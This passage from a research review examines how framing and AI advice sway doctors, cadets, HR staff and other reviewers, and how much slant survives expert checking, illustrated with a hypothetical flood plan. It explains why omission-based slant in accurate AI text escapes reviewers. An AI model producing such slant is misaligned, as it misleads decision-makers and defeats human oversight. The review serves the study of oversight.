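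Everyone in the survey judged an invented drug on paper, and only 56% of the doctors replied. Those who did may have given it less thought than they would give a real prescription.

### Other professionals, and real decisions

Reviews of other studies support the Geneva result on relative figures. *What do we know about communicating risk?* cites several studies that found that presenting a benefit as a relative reduction in risk influences professionals' decisions much more than presenting the same benefit in absolute terms.

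The effect of framing on doctors varies, though. In *Human decision-making in medicine*, a dissertation, the usual framing effect appeared when the patients in a scenario had haemophilia but not when they were intravenous drug users. The physicians' choices resembled those students had made in an earlier study. Across the dozen randomised trials on doctors published by 1999, framing mattered less when a treatment could cause harm, when doctors already held firm views about it, and when they had more clinical experience. This is some evidence that experience protects people from framing effects, but none of those trials measured what doctors did in practice.

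Evidence from real decisions is scarce. In *Effects of outcome framing on treatment decisions in the real world*, Siminoff and Fetting studied how 100 patients and their physicians decided on additional therapy for breast cancer. They expected patients to choose more aggressive treatment when physicians described the outcomes negatively, but found no significant link between how physicians described the outcomes and which treatment patients chose or whether patients took their physician's advice.

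This could mean that framing matters less when someone's own life is at stake. It could also mean that the study was unlikely to detect an effect, since the descriptions were not randomly assigned and physicians tended to describe outcomes in similar ways. The study also concerns patients who had an expert to talk to, not experts reading a text.

*Cognitive biases in clinical decision-making in prehospital critical care* found only three studies that reported on framing in emergency medicine outside hospitals. One was based on 10 interviews, and its researchers saw signs of framing in 5 of them. Interviews can show that framing occurs, but not how often it changes a decision.

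### Doctors who received wrong advice

Experts should be less affected by false statements than other readers, because they can compare them with what they know. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) tested this with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to instruct them and how to evaluate their answers.

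Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT (running GPT-4o) as well as the usual reference sources. For half the doctors, the researchers planted errors in the suggestions for three cases. Three physicians scored the answers without knowing which advice each doctor had received. They assessed which diagnoses the doctor had considered, the evidence for and against each, and the proposed next steps.

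Doctors given sound advice scored 84.9% on average, and those given flawed advice scored 73.3%. The doctors' first choice of diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with sound advice and 76.1% with flawed advice.

The two average scores differ by 11.6 points, but the trial's main result is an adjusted difference of 14.0 points (confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7 in the preprint). An adjusted difference estimates how far apart the groups would have been if they had matched on the other factors in the analysis. With only 22 doctors in each group, one group could easily have had more strong diagnosticians by chance. If that was the group given flawed advice, the 11.6-point difference would understate the harm.

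Both figures average over all six cases, although only three contained errors. If the two groups did equally well on the other three, the entire raw difference came from the flawed cases, and the average score on those was about 62%. Looking at the advice was optional, and according to NEJM Clinician about 70% of participants in each group did so. The effect on those who looked was therefore probably larger.

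In the trial, 20 hours of training wasn't enough to protect the doctors. The trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the training helped, and it didn't compare doctors with lay people. Some of the doctors may also have been quite junior, since those with only provisional registration could take part, according to the registry record reproduced in FindATrial's *Measuring automation bias in doctors using AI for diagnosis*.

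More importantly for the flood plans, the trial tested false advice, not slant. Slanted advice contains no errors for a careful doctor to find, which could make it harder to resist. But it may do less damage if she believes it, because everything it says about the patient is correct. The 14 points therefore don't measure how much slant affects experts, and that effect could be larger or smaller.

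In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026) found that AI helped medical students most where their own diagnoses were weakest. But these students, too, didn't reliably distinguish the cases where it helped them from those where it misled them.

### Cadets and enemy aircraft

The clearest result in favour of trained people comes from the United States Military Academy at West Point. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets with 702 members of the public from nine countries, all aged 25 or under and with some university education. Participants had to use the shape of an aircraft's wings, wing tips and tail to decide whether it belonged to their own side or the enemy's.

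After five practice rounds with feedback, each person judged ten aircraft, with 7 or 10 seconds for each. In most rounds, the person then received a recommendation from either an AI or a human analyst and could keep or change the first answer. It was random whether the recommendation was right and whether the source was described as extensively tested or still being tested.

The main analysis covers the easier rounds with AI advice, in which people could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice. Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of these rounds, and the public in 9.0%. These rounds include ones where the AI was right. When Kahn and colleagues looked only at rounds with wrong advice and adjusted for differences such as age and sex, the rates were 8.3% for cadets (confidence interval 4.4% to 12.1%) and 18.2% for the public (15.0% to 21.3%), so cadets were less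 than half as likely to switch to the AI's wrong answer.

Cadets also paid more attention than the public to how reliable the source was supposed to be. They changed their answers in 8.5% of rounds when the source had been extensively tested and in 4.6% when it hadn't, while the public's rates were almost identical (11.7% and 11.4%). Relying more on tested sources is usually sensible outside an experiment, but it would also give a dishonest supplier a reason to exaggerate how much its system had been tested.

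Kahn and colleagues report that cadets and the public rejected correct advice about equally often, in 44.4% and 45.1% of rounds. These similar rates are poor evidence that cadets were no better than the public at using correct advice, because the researchers counted people as rejecting it if they didn't switch to it, and seem to have included people who had already given the right answer. A cadet who was right from the start and kept her answer would then count as rejecting good advice. The AI advised in four of the nine conditions, so 236 cadets with five easier rounds each should have received its advice about 524 times. The analysis covers 516 rounds, which is too close to 524 for the researchers to have dropped the rounds where the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer.

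### Was it the training?

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and experience with AI explain the difference, but acknowledge they can't prove it. The cadets knew more about AI than the public did, but within the analysis, people with a stronger background in AI were no less likely to follow wrong advice.

Skill at the task itself is another possible explanation. In the practice rounds, cadets identified 77% of the aircraft correctly and the public 52%, compared with the 50% expected from guessing between two answers. Someone who can't tell the aircraft apart can't judge whether the AI has identified them correctly. Practice scores didn't predict who followed wrong advice either, but five rounds are a crude measure of skill.

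The groups differed in other ways too. The public took the survey in 2022 and the cadets in May 2025, by which time many more people had used a chatbot and seen it make mistakes. The cadets all attended one institution and received a small amount of course credit for taking part.

The cadets' average age was 22.8, so the result may not apply to officers who have spent years working with targeting systems. Those officers would know more, but they might also have come to rely on a system that was nearly always right. Still, the experiment is a counterexample to the idea that trained people are as easy to mislead as everyone else.

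### Knowing more and demanding more

Expertise may help readers tell sound plans from unsound ones (sensitivity) more than it keeps a plan's presentation from changing how much evidence they demand (criterion). That would make the medical surveys and the aircraft experiment easier to reconcile.

Suppose an engineer has a sensitivity of 2.5 and a council member a sensitivity of 1. Both start with a neutral criterion of 0, and a glowing description lowers each criterion by 0.4.

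| Reader | Unsound plans approved after a plain description | Unsound plans approved after a glowing description |
|---|---|---|
| Council member | 31% | 46% |
| Engineer | 11% | 20% |

Both readers lowered their standards by the same amount, but the slant adds 9 percentage points to the engineer's rate of wrong approvals and 15 to the council member's. An experiment that counted only wrong approvals would therefore find the expert less affected. The engineer still makes far fewer mistakes, but she now approves nearly twice as many unsound plans as before.

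Her advantage shrinks further when both options are sound. In the aircraft task, people who could see the right answer had a reason to ignore the AI. The lung cancer problem, which is closer to the choice between Plans A and B, had no right answer, and the wording influenced doctors as it did everyone else.

This account fits the results, but researchers haven't shown that it holds for professionals. Neither the Geneva survey nor the trial in Pakistan measured sensitivity and the criterion separately. Benk and Miller did, but the "experts" whose criterion matched everyone else's were lay people who knew more about word puzzles. A professional who has seen a flood wall fail might well demand more evidence than a beginner. Adam and colleagues' crisis-line experiment suggests otherwise, since clinicians followed direct recommendations nearly as closely as lay people did.

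Expertise is also narrow, and most plans cover more than one field. The city's engineer would probably question a claim that plan A has a 96% chance of holding, and she might notice that the text doesn't mention the ground under the wall. But she knows no more than other readers about what an eight-month bridge closure would cost the shops on the far bank. The council may still give her opinion on that extra weight because of her expertise in walls.

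## How much of a slant remains after an expert has reviewed the plan?

Nobody seems to have measured how much of the slant in an AI-written plan remains after expert review. The number to look for is the survival ratio, which is the difference in adoption rates between a slanted and a neutral version of a plan after review, divided by the same difference before review.

Suppose 70% of council members adopt plan A after reading a slanted text and 40% after reading a neutral one, a gap of 30 percentage points. If an engineer first reviews each text and the council reads what she passes on, the shares are 62% and 42%. Review has therefore removed a third of the slant's effect, leaving a gap of 20 points and a survival ratio of 20/30, or about 0.67.

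A ratio of 0 means review removes the whole effect, and a ratio of 1 means it removes none. The ratio could exceed 1 if the engineer's approval made the council more willing to believe a slanted text. The ratio doesn't measure how strict the review is. If a demanding engineer cut adoption of plan A from 70% to 50% for the slanted text and from 40% to 20% for the neutral one, the ratio would still be 1, because the gap between the two texts would still be 30 percentage points.

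### What a study would have to randomise

Researchers would have to randomly assign readers to one of two versions of the text, and randomly decide whether an expert reviews it before they read it, which makes four groups. They would also have to randomly assign the versions to the reviewing engineers, since the most careful ones might otherwise get the slanted texts. The engineers shouldn't be told which version they have. The study would need several reviewers and several plans, because one very observant engineer or one obvious omission could otherwise decide the result.

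The study would also have to be large, because the ratio of two uncertain gaps is more uncertain than either gap. With 200 readers in each of the four groups, the 0.67 in the example would have a confidence interval of about 0.3 to 1.1, even before allowing for differences between reviewers. A study of that size couldn't distinguish a review that removes most of the slant from one that removes none of it.

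No study found so far randomises both the slant and the review. The closest evidence comes from experiments that use part of this design and from doctors who check AI drafts.

### Professionals who could overrule a biased system

In the summer of 2023, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues asked 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to choose between pairs of applicants for a job or a loan (*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). The applicants were real people who had already done a paid task, and the professionals earned more if they picked someone who had done well on it.

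One group chose without help. Another saw grades from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and a third saw grades from a "generic" AI that strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

The professionals followed the two systems about equally often. They had tended to favour women when deciding on their own, but they favoured men when they used the generic system. This happened even though the researchers had told them that the generic system took gender and nationality into account and that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

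The professionals did not follow the grades closely, though. Even when the system graded one applicant two steps above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with about 50% if they had ignored the grades. This weak influence on each choice was still enough to reverse the direction of the group's bias. Most of the professionals would have earned more by always following either system, and departing from the grades did not protect female applicants.

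This experiment measured how much bias remained in trained professionals' final decisions, but it had no separate review stage. The professionals were both the readers and the reviewers, so there is no measure of bias before review from which to calculate the share that remained.

An experiment on screening résumés suggests that much more of an AI's bias can remain in people's decisions. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), 528 people chose candidates with help from simulated AI models whose recommendations were biased to different degrees. According to HR Dive, people chose White and non-White candidates at equal rates when they had no AI or a neutral one. With a moderately biased AI, their preferences matched its bias, and with a severely biased one, their decisions were only slightly less biased than its recommendations.

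Human involvement therefore removed little of the severe bias compared with letting the AI decide alone. However, these participants don't appear to have been hiring experts, and favouring one race in a recommendation is a cruder slant than playing down a bridge closure in a plan.

### Doctors who check AI drafts

In a simulation by Biro and colleagues (2025), 20 primary care physicians reviewed AI-drafted replies to 18 patient messages, editing them as they saw fit before "sending" them. Four drafts contained errors, which Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists:

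- a typo in the name of a medicine
- outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination
- a failure to recognise urgent signs of a possible blood clot
- a reply that treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* tested whether 20 physicians could spot four errors in AI-generated responses. Each error was missed by at least 13 of them. The average physician missed about two thirds of the errors, and only one physician caught all four.

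Between 35% and 45% of the physicians sent the erroneous drafts without any edits. At least 65% missed each error, so at least a fifth must have edited each draft without correcting its error. A council therefore can't conclude from an engineer's many corrections to a plan that she found what was wrong with it.

Nine in ten of the physicians said they trusted the AI's performance. Biro and colleagues suggest that the physicians may have become less vigilant because most of the drafts were fine. The simulation apparently had no group writing replies from scratch, so it doesn't show how many physicians would have overlooked the child's ketoacidosis without the misleading draft.

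Doctors handled an invented fact better in a study from Seoul. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2025), six emergency physicians wrote discharge notes by hand for 50 past cases, then edited AI drafts for the same cases an hour later.

An audit of the 50 drafts found six with omissions and one that described a splint and a dressing nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians removed this invention, and the least experienced left it in. One invention is too few to estimate how often physicians catch them. Even if the six physicians were a random sample, five out of six would be compatible with a true catch rate anywhere from 36% to nearly 100%.

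Song and colleagues don't report whether the physicians put the missing items back. The researchers did check the handwritten notes, and in 21 of 36 cases the physician had left out the same item as the AI. They take this as a sign that the items weren't critical to safety. That is plausible, but physicians can also forget something important, and the other 15 notes included the item.

Review may even cause omissions. Independent physicians rated the notes for completeness on a scale from 1 to 5, without knowing who or what had written them. The AI drafts averaged 4.34, the edited drafts 4.23 and the handwritten notes 4.03. Editing made the notes more concise, but it apparently removed some useful content along with the padding.

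The physicians' edited notes kept much of the AI's wording, which is the most relevant result for slant. On a measure of shared word sequences that runs from 0 to 1, the edited notes scored 0.83 against the AI drafts and 0.69 against the notes the same physicians had written an hour earlier. One physician was an exception to this pattern.

The wording the physicians kept from the drafts did no obvious harm, as raters found the edited notes more useful than the handwritten ones. But if the drafts had described every patient a little too positively, much of that slant would probably have remained. The physicians spent a median of 32 seconds editing each note, compared with 69.5 seconds writing one by hand, which left little time for rephrasing.

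### Why a missing fact is harder to notice

A reviewer can compare a false statement with what she knows. A physician who reads that someone applied a splint only has to remember, or look up, that nobody did. When a fact is missing, she has nothing to compare, so she has to think of the fact herself or look for it.

Suppose the text on plan A makes 30 claims and the engineers' file contains 600 facts. An expert can check the text for false statements with 30 comparisons, but checking for omissions means going through all 600 facts, finding the ones the text leaves out, and deciding which of those it should include.

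An omission is harmless if knowing the fact wouldn't change the reader's choice, and this will be true of nearly all omissions. In the earlier example, plan A had an advantage of 10 million, and each month of bridge closure reduced it by 2 million. The council would choose plan A whether or not the text mentioned a two-month closure. Only a closure of more than five months would change its choice.

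The reviewer therefore has to find the missing fact and judge how much it matters to someone else. An engineer might see eight months of detours as a normal part of building a flood wall and not think to mention them in the plan.

The results of Biro and colleagues' simulation don't fit this explanation neatly. The misspelt medicine and the outdated vaccination advice were false statements, while the blood clot and ketoacidosis replies mainly lacked an urgent warning. Yet the physicians missed all four at similar rates, at least 65% for each and about 67% on average. A false statement is easier to catch only if the reviewer reads it closely and knows the correct information. A reviewer can easily overlook a one-letter error in a medicine's name, and won't notice outdated advice without knowing the current version.

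### What clinicians change when they edit

Clinicians who edit AI-drafted notes mostly correct facts. In *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied 200 notes from a Californian medical centre. AI systems had drafted the notes from conversations with patients, and 73 clinicians had then edited them. The researchers sorted 713 edited passages by what had changed, and a passage could count in more than one category.

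| What the edit changed | Share of edited passages |
|---|---|
| Tests, procedures and lab orders | 40.0% |
| Symptoms | 30.3% |
| Medicines | 27.3% |
| Diagnoses | 25.9% |
| How certain a statement sounded | 4.1% |
| Empathy, rapport or politeness | 3.1% |

The edits in the last two rows are the closest to framing. An edit to certainty might change "due to" into "likely due to". Such edits may be rare because clinicians overlook slanted wording, or because the drafts contained little of it. To tell which, someone would have to count the passages that needed such an edit and didn't get one. The sample also contains only drafts that clinicians had edited, so it doesn't show how often they accepted a draft unchanged.

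These clinicians did repair omissions, such as a missing dose, the detail that a patient's cramps came at night, or the fact that someone lived with a spouse. But they had been in the room with the patient, so they knew what the draft should have said. An engineer who surveyed the riverbank herself would have the same advantage when reviewing a flood plan, but an outside consultant who first learned about the project from the AI's text would not.

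There are other hints that the tone of an AI draft survives editing. In examples from one trial described in *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025), physicians changed the substance of AI-drafted replies but kept the pleasantries. In a simulation, six cancer doctors wrote replies that were longer and more similar to one another with AI help than without it. Neither study examined whether the remaining AI wording influenced patients.

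### Drafts that nobody uses

A reviewer can also discard the draft, and in practice clinicians often do. In the trials that Hu and colleagues collected, staff used 12%, 17.5% and 20% of AI-drafted replies to patients. The 17.5% rate rose to 35.8% in a later phase that added nurses. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) found a usage rate of 19.4% among 75 professionals in New York, which rose from 12% to 20% after changes to the model's instructions.

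In the trial with the 17.5% rate, staff used only 2.6% of drafts with little or no editing. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* also reports that adoption was low and that drafts almost always needed edits. The share used with little or no editing was much higher, at 35% to 45%, in Biro and colleagues' simulation, where participants had to review every draft and ignoring one wasn't a natural option.

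Discarding drafts limits the influence of a slant, even one the reviewer never notices. Suppose a physician ignores 80% of drafts at random and writes her own replies instead. If the ignored drafts have no effect on her, the survival ratio can't be much above 0.2, even if she sends all the others unedited. But she may read a draft before dismissing it and carry some of its emphasis into her own reply. A low rate of use also doesn't always mean that physicians rejected the drafts, since 80% of the messages in the New York study never got a reply.

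A council is less likely to discard a plan than a clinician is to discard a drafted reply to a patient, because a reply takes a minute or two to write, while a second flood plan could take months. Clinicians may also lose little by ignoring a draft. The Center for Technology and Behavioral Health's *AI drafts for patient portal replies may increase primary care clinician editing* reports that drafts can add to the editing work, based on a Dartmouth-led analysis of more than 146,000 patient conversations. As models write better drafts, people will probably keep more of them, along with any slant they contain.

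### Editing an AI's step-by-step plan

The only study here in which people edited actual plans gives little reason to expect editing to help. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), 248 members of the public used an assistant based on GPT-3.5, an old model, for six everyday tasks. The assistant wrote a plan for each task and then carried it out in a simulation. Three of the plans were flawed. About half of the participants (121) could edit the plans before the assistant carried them out, and 104 of them changed at least one plan.

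The researchers rated every plan from 1 to 5. The table gives the average rating of the final plans in each of the two groups that could edit, including plans that people left unchanged.

| Task | Original plan | After editing |
|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | 2.0 | 2.3 and 2.4 |
| Pay a credit card bill | 3.0 | 2.9 and 2.9 |
| Book a television repair | 3.0 | 2.7 and 2.9 |
| Set alarms | 5.0 | 4.3 and 4.8 |
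| Book flights | 5.0 | 4.6 and 4.8 |
| Plan a trip to Japan | 5.0 | 4.7 and 4.6 |

Editing improved only the currency plan, which had combined two transactions into one step. The assistant could carry out just one action per step, so it always failed at this task when nobody edited the plan, and succeeded 10% to 13% of the time when someone did. All three plans that had been correct became worse after editing.

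Most people didn't notice anything wrong with the flawed plans. In the groups that couldn't edit the plans, 79% to 97% said they trusted a flawed plan to give the right result, depending on the task and group. Letting people edit didn't make their trust more accurate.

Some of the damage may come from the format. A plan could lose marks because a participant split a step incorrectly, which is a mistake in using the software rather than in planning a flight or an alarm. An engineer editing a flood plan in plain English wouldn't have that problem, and she would know far more about the subject than these participants knew about the assistant. But the study does show that people can edit a plan actively without being good at finding what needs editing.

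### When checking makes people more confident

Extra time for checking doesn't guarantee a better judgment. For *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) hired 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom to answer 48 difficult questions each on contract law, rules of evidence, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. For each question, participants gave their own estimate, read an answer by GPT-4, then spent about 20 minutes researching online. They knew that the model was usually but not always right, and it was right on 75% of the questions.

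People were more confident in the model's answer after their research than before it, even when the answer was wrong. This also held for those who could earn $15 for each correct answer. They moved less towards wrong answers than towards right ones, so the research helped them somewhat in telling the two apart. But their final answers were correct about 74% of the time, no better than if they had copied the model.

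A separate group of ten people who researched the same questions without seeing any AI answer scored 73%. Two of them did better than all 106 people in the main experiment, though two others did worse than nearly everyone. With only ten people, this is only weak evidence that seeing the model's answers lowered the best researchers' scores.

Recchia and colleagues attribute the rise in confidence to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports what a person already believes. People may have become more confident whenever they found support for any part of the model's answer. Suppose a wrong answer rests on ten claims and only one is false. Someone who checks five of them at random has a 50% chance of finding nothing wrong.

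A slanted plan makes this worse, because all ten claims in the text on plan A are true. An engineer who checks them all may trust the text more than a colleague who checked nothing, although she has learned nothing about the bridge closure it leaves out. She would be right to trust the writer's accuracy, but an accurate text can still omit something that matters.

The freelancers were not experts in these subjects. A surgeon would have had more knowledge for checking the model's answers to the surgery questions. In another experiment by the same team, 192 people questioned a model about similar problems. Reading arguments for both possible answers first made them more accurate when the model was wrong, but not overall, so this might help reviewers.

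### Why catching errors is only a proxy

The survival ratio measures how much of a text's effect on decisions remains after review. Biro and colleagues' physicians missed two thirds of the errors, but that figure measures mistakes left in the text, so it is not an estimate of the survival ratio. Its match with the 0.67 in the opening example is a coincidence.

Suppose the slanted text raises adoption of plan A by 30 points, 24 from leaving out the bridge closure and 6 from twelve warmly worded sentences. For simplicity, assume these effects add up.

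| What the engineer does | Slanted features she corrects | Effect that remains | Survival ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds the bridge closure, leaves the warm sentences | 1 of 13 | 6 points | 0.2 |
| Tones down all the warm sentences, misses the bridge | 12 of 13 | 24 points | 0.8 |

The engineer who corrects 12 of the 13 features leaves four times as much of the effect in place as the one who corrects a single feature.

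An error rate can also overstate the harm from missed errors. A physician who overlooks a misspelt medicine may do no harm if the pharmacist knows what she meant. A reviewer who leaves a text unchanged can still tell the council to reject the plan, or mention the bridge when she presents it.

Slant can also be harder to remove than error because it may change the reviewer's own opinion of the plan. The doctors in the 2025 trial in Pakistan gave worse diagnoses after receiving flawed advice. A reviewer who has come to prefer plan A has less reason to look for its drawbacks. If she then approves the text, council members may count her opinion as independent support for plan A, even though the slanted text they are reading helped shape it.

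## What reduces these effects?

Warnings, written justifications and confidence signals have each reduced the influence of bad or one-sided AI advice in at least one experiment, but none removed it completely. Most of these experiments used false advice or open persuasion, so it is uncertain how well these remedies work on a plan that is accurate but slanted.

A remedy should also leave people able to use good advice. A council member who learns to reject everything an AI writes avoids its slant but loses its help. In signal detection terms, a good remedy raises sensitivity, the ability to tell good advice from slanted advice, whereas blanket distrust only makes the criterion for accepting any advice stricter.

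### Warning the reader

The easiest remedy is a sentence telling people that the AI makes mistakes. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) reports three preregistered experiments that tested this. Participants played doctors and diagnosed an invented disease by judging whether pictures of tissue had more dark or light cells. An AI's diagnosis appeared above each of the first 60 pictures. It was wrong on ten, all with the same mix of dark and light cells. Participants then diagnosed 25 more pictures without the AI.

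The table gives the error rates on the kind of picture that the AI got wrong.

| Experiment | What people read about the AI | Errors with the AI on | Errors with the AI off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (175 students) | "20% of the recommendations are wrong" | 13% | 7% |
| 1 | "80% of the recommendations are correct" | 20% | 13% |
| 1 | Nothing about accuracy | 29% | 19% |
| 2 (198 adults) | AI can be biased and make errors | 17% | 14% |
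| 2 | No warning | 30% | 28% |
| 3 (243 adults) | AI can be biased and make errors | 32% | 15% |
| 3 | No warning | 35% | 24% |
| 3 | The warning, but no AI advice at any point | 4% | 6% |

Vicente and Matute recommend stating the AI's error rate instead of its accuracy rate. Their first experiment supports this only weakly. People who read the error rate made the fewest mistakes, but their advantage over those who read the accuracy rate could easily be due to chance. The only significant difference was between the error-rate group and the group that read nothing about accuracy, and it appeared only in the second half of the pictures with AI advice.

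Knowing how often the AI fails also doesn't seem to be enough. The group that had read nothing about accuracy followed the AI's wrong advice most often, yet afterwards gave the best estimate of its error rate (22%, when the true rate was 17%). A council member may know that one plan in six is misdescribed without knowing which one.

The general warning clearly helped in the second experiment, but in the third it made little difference while people had the AI's advice. On a rough average of the two experiments, the warning prevented about 9 errors per 100 misleading pictures, with a confidence interval of about 1 to 16. Vicente and Matute argue that in the third experiment the warning still protected people after the AI was gone, because only the unwarned group then did significantly worse than people who had never had AI advice. But the difference in error rates between the warned and unwarned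 groups (15% and 24%) was not significant.

Where the warnings worked, they seem to have made people more accurate, not just less trusting. In the first experiment, people who knew the AI's error rate made no more mistakes than the others on pictures the AI got right. In the third, warned and unwarned people rated their trust in medical AI almost equally, at 6.2 and 6.3 out of 9. But the task was so easy that someone who ignored the AI would have lost very little accuracy. A warning might do more harm on tasks where people need the AI's help.

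*A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) tested a warning that comes closer to describing slant. It explained that people can instruct language models to persuade or manipulate, and that the models may "present information in a biased or selective way". In two preregistered studies, 3,208 Americans talked with a chatbot instructed to change their political views. One study used GPT-4.1 and covered denser housing, and the other used Grok 4.5 and covered fifteen political questions.

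The warning reduced the change in people's attitudes by 48% (confidence interval 37% to 59%), a small effect of about 2 points on a scale from 0 to 100. Telling some people in the second study which side the chatbot would argue for had no detectable additional effect. People can probably tell within a message or two that a chatbot is arguing against denser housing, but they may never notice that a flood plan is slanted.

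Trust in AI in general fell by less than one point out of 100, which could be due to chance. We don't know whether people became more accurate, because political opinions can't be marked right or wrong. Every chatbot in these studies was trying to persuade, so Orchinik and Rand couldn't test whether the warning would make people discount even-handed advice too.

A warning may work less well when people have no opinion to defend. In the e-book experiment, a warning combined with "Sponsored" labels had no clear effect on what people chose. Readers may also stop noticing a warning that appears on every screen, like the small print under most chatbots.

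### Making the reviewer give reasons

Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec (2026), in *Think Before You Accept*, showed a note of that kind to every participant, and many still accepted bad advice. Their 129 participants were students on a data science course at an American university. Each wrote a short research proposal and received eight suggestions for improving it from GPT-4.1. Four suggestions were sound and four had deliberate flaws:

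- an invented or misapplied theory, with fictitious references
- an irrelevant source of data
- a wrong interpretation of possible results
- a structure that didn't suit a proposal.

All the students had to accept or reject each suggestion separately, and a randomly chosen half also had to write a brief reason for each decision. The students who had to give reasons accepted fewer of the flawed suggestions (41%, compared with 65% for the other students), a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. They also accepted slightly more of the sound suggestions (86%, compared with 81%), but that difference was not statistically significant.

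This is the clearest sign of better judgment among these remedies. If accepting a sound suggestion counts as a hit and accepting a flawed one as a false alarm, the group averages imply that sensitivity (*d′*) rose from about 0.5 to 1.3. The criterion (*c*) rose from about −0.6 to −0.4, so the students became slightly stricter and much better at telling sound suggestions from flawed ones.

The main drawback of writing reasons was the extra time. Among students who rejected at least one suggestion, the median time for all eight decisions was 297 seconds when they wrote reasons and 121 seconds when they didn't, or about 22 seconds more per suggestion. At that rate, an engineer would need about 11 extra minutes to give a reason for each of the 30 claims in a flood plan.

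Many of the students' written reasons were poor. The most common reason for accepting a flawed suggestion was a vague endorsement such as "worth adding". Other students repeated the benefits the AI had claimed without checking whether they applied. Most students who rejected the wrong interpretation of results identified the mistake in its logic. But students often rejected the irrelevant data source or the unsuitable structure simply as "unnecessary", and some gave the same few words for every flawed suggestion.

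The requirement may therefore have worked partly by slowing students down. Tao and colleagues say their design shows the requirement's effect but not exactly how it worked.

Slant is harder to catch by having people justify the statements they keep. An engineer who has to justify keeping "plan A has a 90% chance of holding" can honestly write that the figure is correct. She won't have to justify leaving out the bridge closure, because the text never mentions it. Asking her to write down each plan's worst drawback, and who would bear it, would give her a reason to look for such omissions, but none of these experiments tested that.

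### Showing the reviewer where to doubt

Another approach is to direct the reviewer's attention to the advice most likely to be wrong. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), 72 doctors with training in AI assessed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the six recommendations contained deliberate, clinically significant errors.

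Half of the doctors in the trial were a comparison group that saw only the recommendations. The other half also saw two cues. The first was ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test, meant to give the doctors realistic expectations. The second was a numerical accuracy rating for each case, shown with a red, amber or green traffic light. The researchers calculated this rating by averaging the judgments of three language models from different families.

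Reviewers who didn't know which group each doctor was in scored the reasoning of the group with cues 7.6 percentage points higher (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). In the similar trial in Pakistan, flawed advice had lowered scores by 14.0 points, so the cues may recover about half of such a loss. That comparison is rough, because the two trials used different doctors and different versions of ChatGPT.

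The score covers all six cases together, so it doesn't show whether the doctors rejected more of the flawed advice, made better use of the sound advice, or did both. The trial also tested the two cues together. The traffic light seems more likely to have caused most of the effect, because ChatGPT's general accuracy is the same for every case and can't identify the three bad recommendations.

Using three more models to rate each recommendation adds a modest running cost. But if all three miss an error, the doctor sees a reassuring light beside bad advice and may check the advice less carefully than she would have with no light.

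This is a particular danger with slant. Because the traffic light rates accuracy, it could correctly show green for a flood plan that omits the bridge closure, and the council could easily mistake that for a rating of the whole plan.

### Changing the advice itself

An AI can also help people resist a slant that comes from somewhere else. BIT's *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025) reports an experiment by the Behavioural Insights Team, a research organisation that began as the British government's nudge unit. In August 2025, 3,793 adults in the United Kingdom and the United States made choices in scenarios designed to trigger four well-known biases:

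- **Sunk cost:** People had booked a hotel room for a meeting when a better room became available free. Some had already paid $300, others only a $30 deposit. Neither payment was refundable, so a larger one was no reason to keep the hotel.
- **Outcome bias:** A taxi driver had taken the route that was late less often (11% of trips, against 15%). In one version the passenger caught the flight, and in the other the passenger missed it. People then chose a route for the next trip.
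- **Anchoring:** People estimated how many babies are born in the United States each day, after seeing a random figure of either 100 or 50,000.
- **Decoy effect:** People chose between a cheap online magazine subscription and an expensive one with print and online access. Half also saw a dominated option, print alone at the price of both.

One group had no AI. A second could click to consult Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model from Google. A third had to message the AI before they could answer. A fourth also had to message the AI first, but theirs was told to ask questions that prompt reflection and not to supply answers.

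The table shows how far the irrelevant detail shifted people's choices or estimates. An asterisk marks a significant difference from the group with no AI.

| Bias | No AI | AI on request | AI by default | AI that prompts reflection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk cost | 29 points | 23 points | 16 points* | 24 points |
| Outcome bias | 32 points | 26 points | 10 points* | 25 points |
| Anchoring (median estimate) | 24,000 births | 10,000 births* | 2,000 births* | 20,000 births |
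| Decoy effect (fewer choosing the cheap subscription) | 10 points | 18 points* | 30 points* | 17 points |

Giving advice by default reduced three biases and tripled the fourth. The three that fell involved questions with a defensible right answer, which the AI could give. For example, among people who had already paid for the hotel, the share who kept the worse room fell from about 52% to 32%.

The magazine question has no right answer, because the best choice depends on how much someone values print. BIT found that the AI could recognize that the decoy was there to sell the expensive subscription, and then still call that subscription the most logical choice. The choice between plans A and B is more like the magazine question.

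The reflective version, which leaves the decision to the person, didn't significantly reduce any of the four biases. It did make people more consistent across two versions of a moral dilemma, one where someone can save five lives by switching a train to another track and one where they can do so by pushing a man in front of it.

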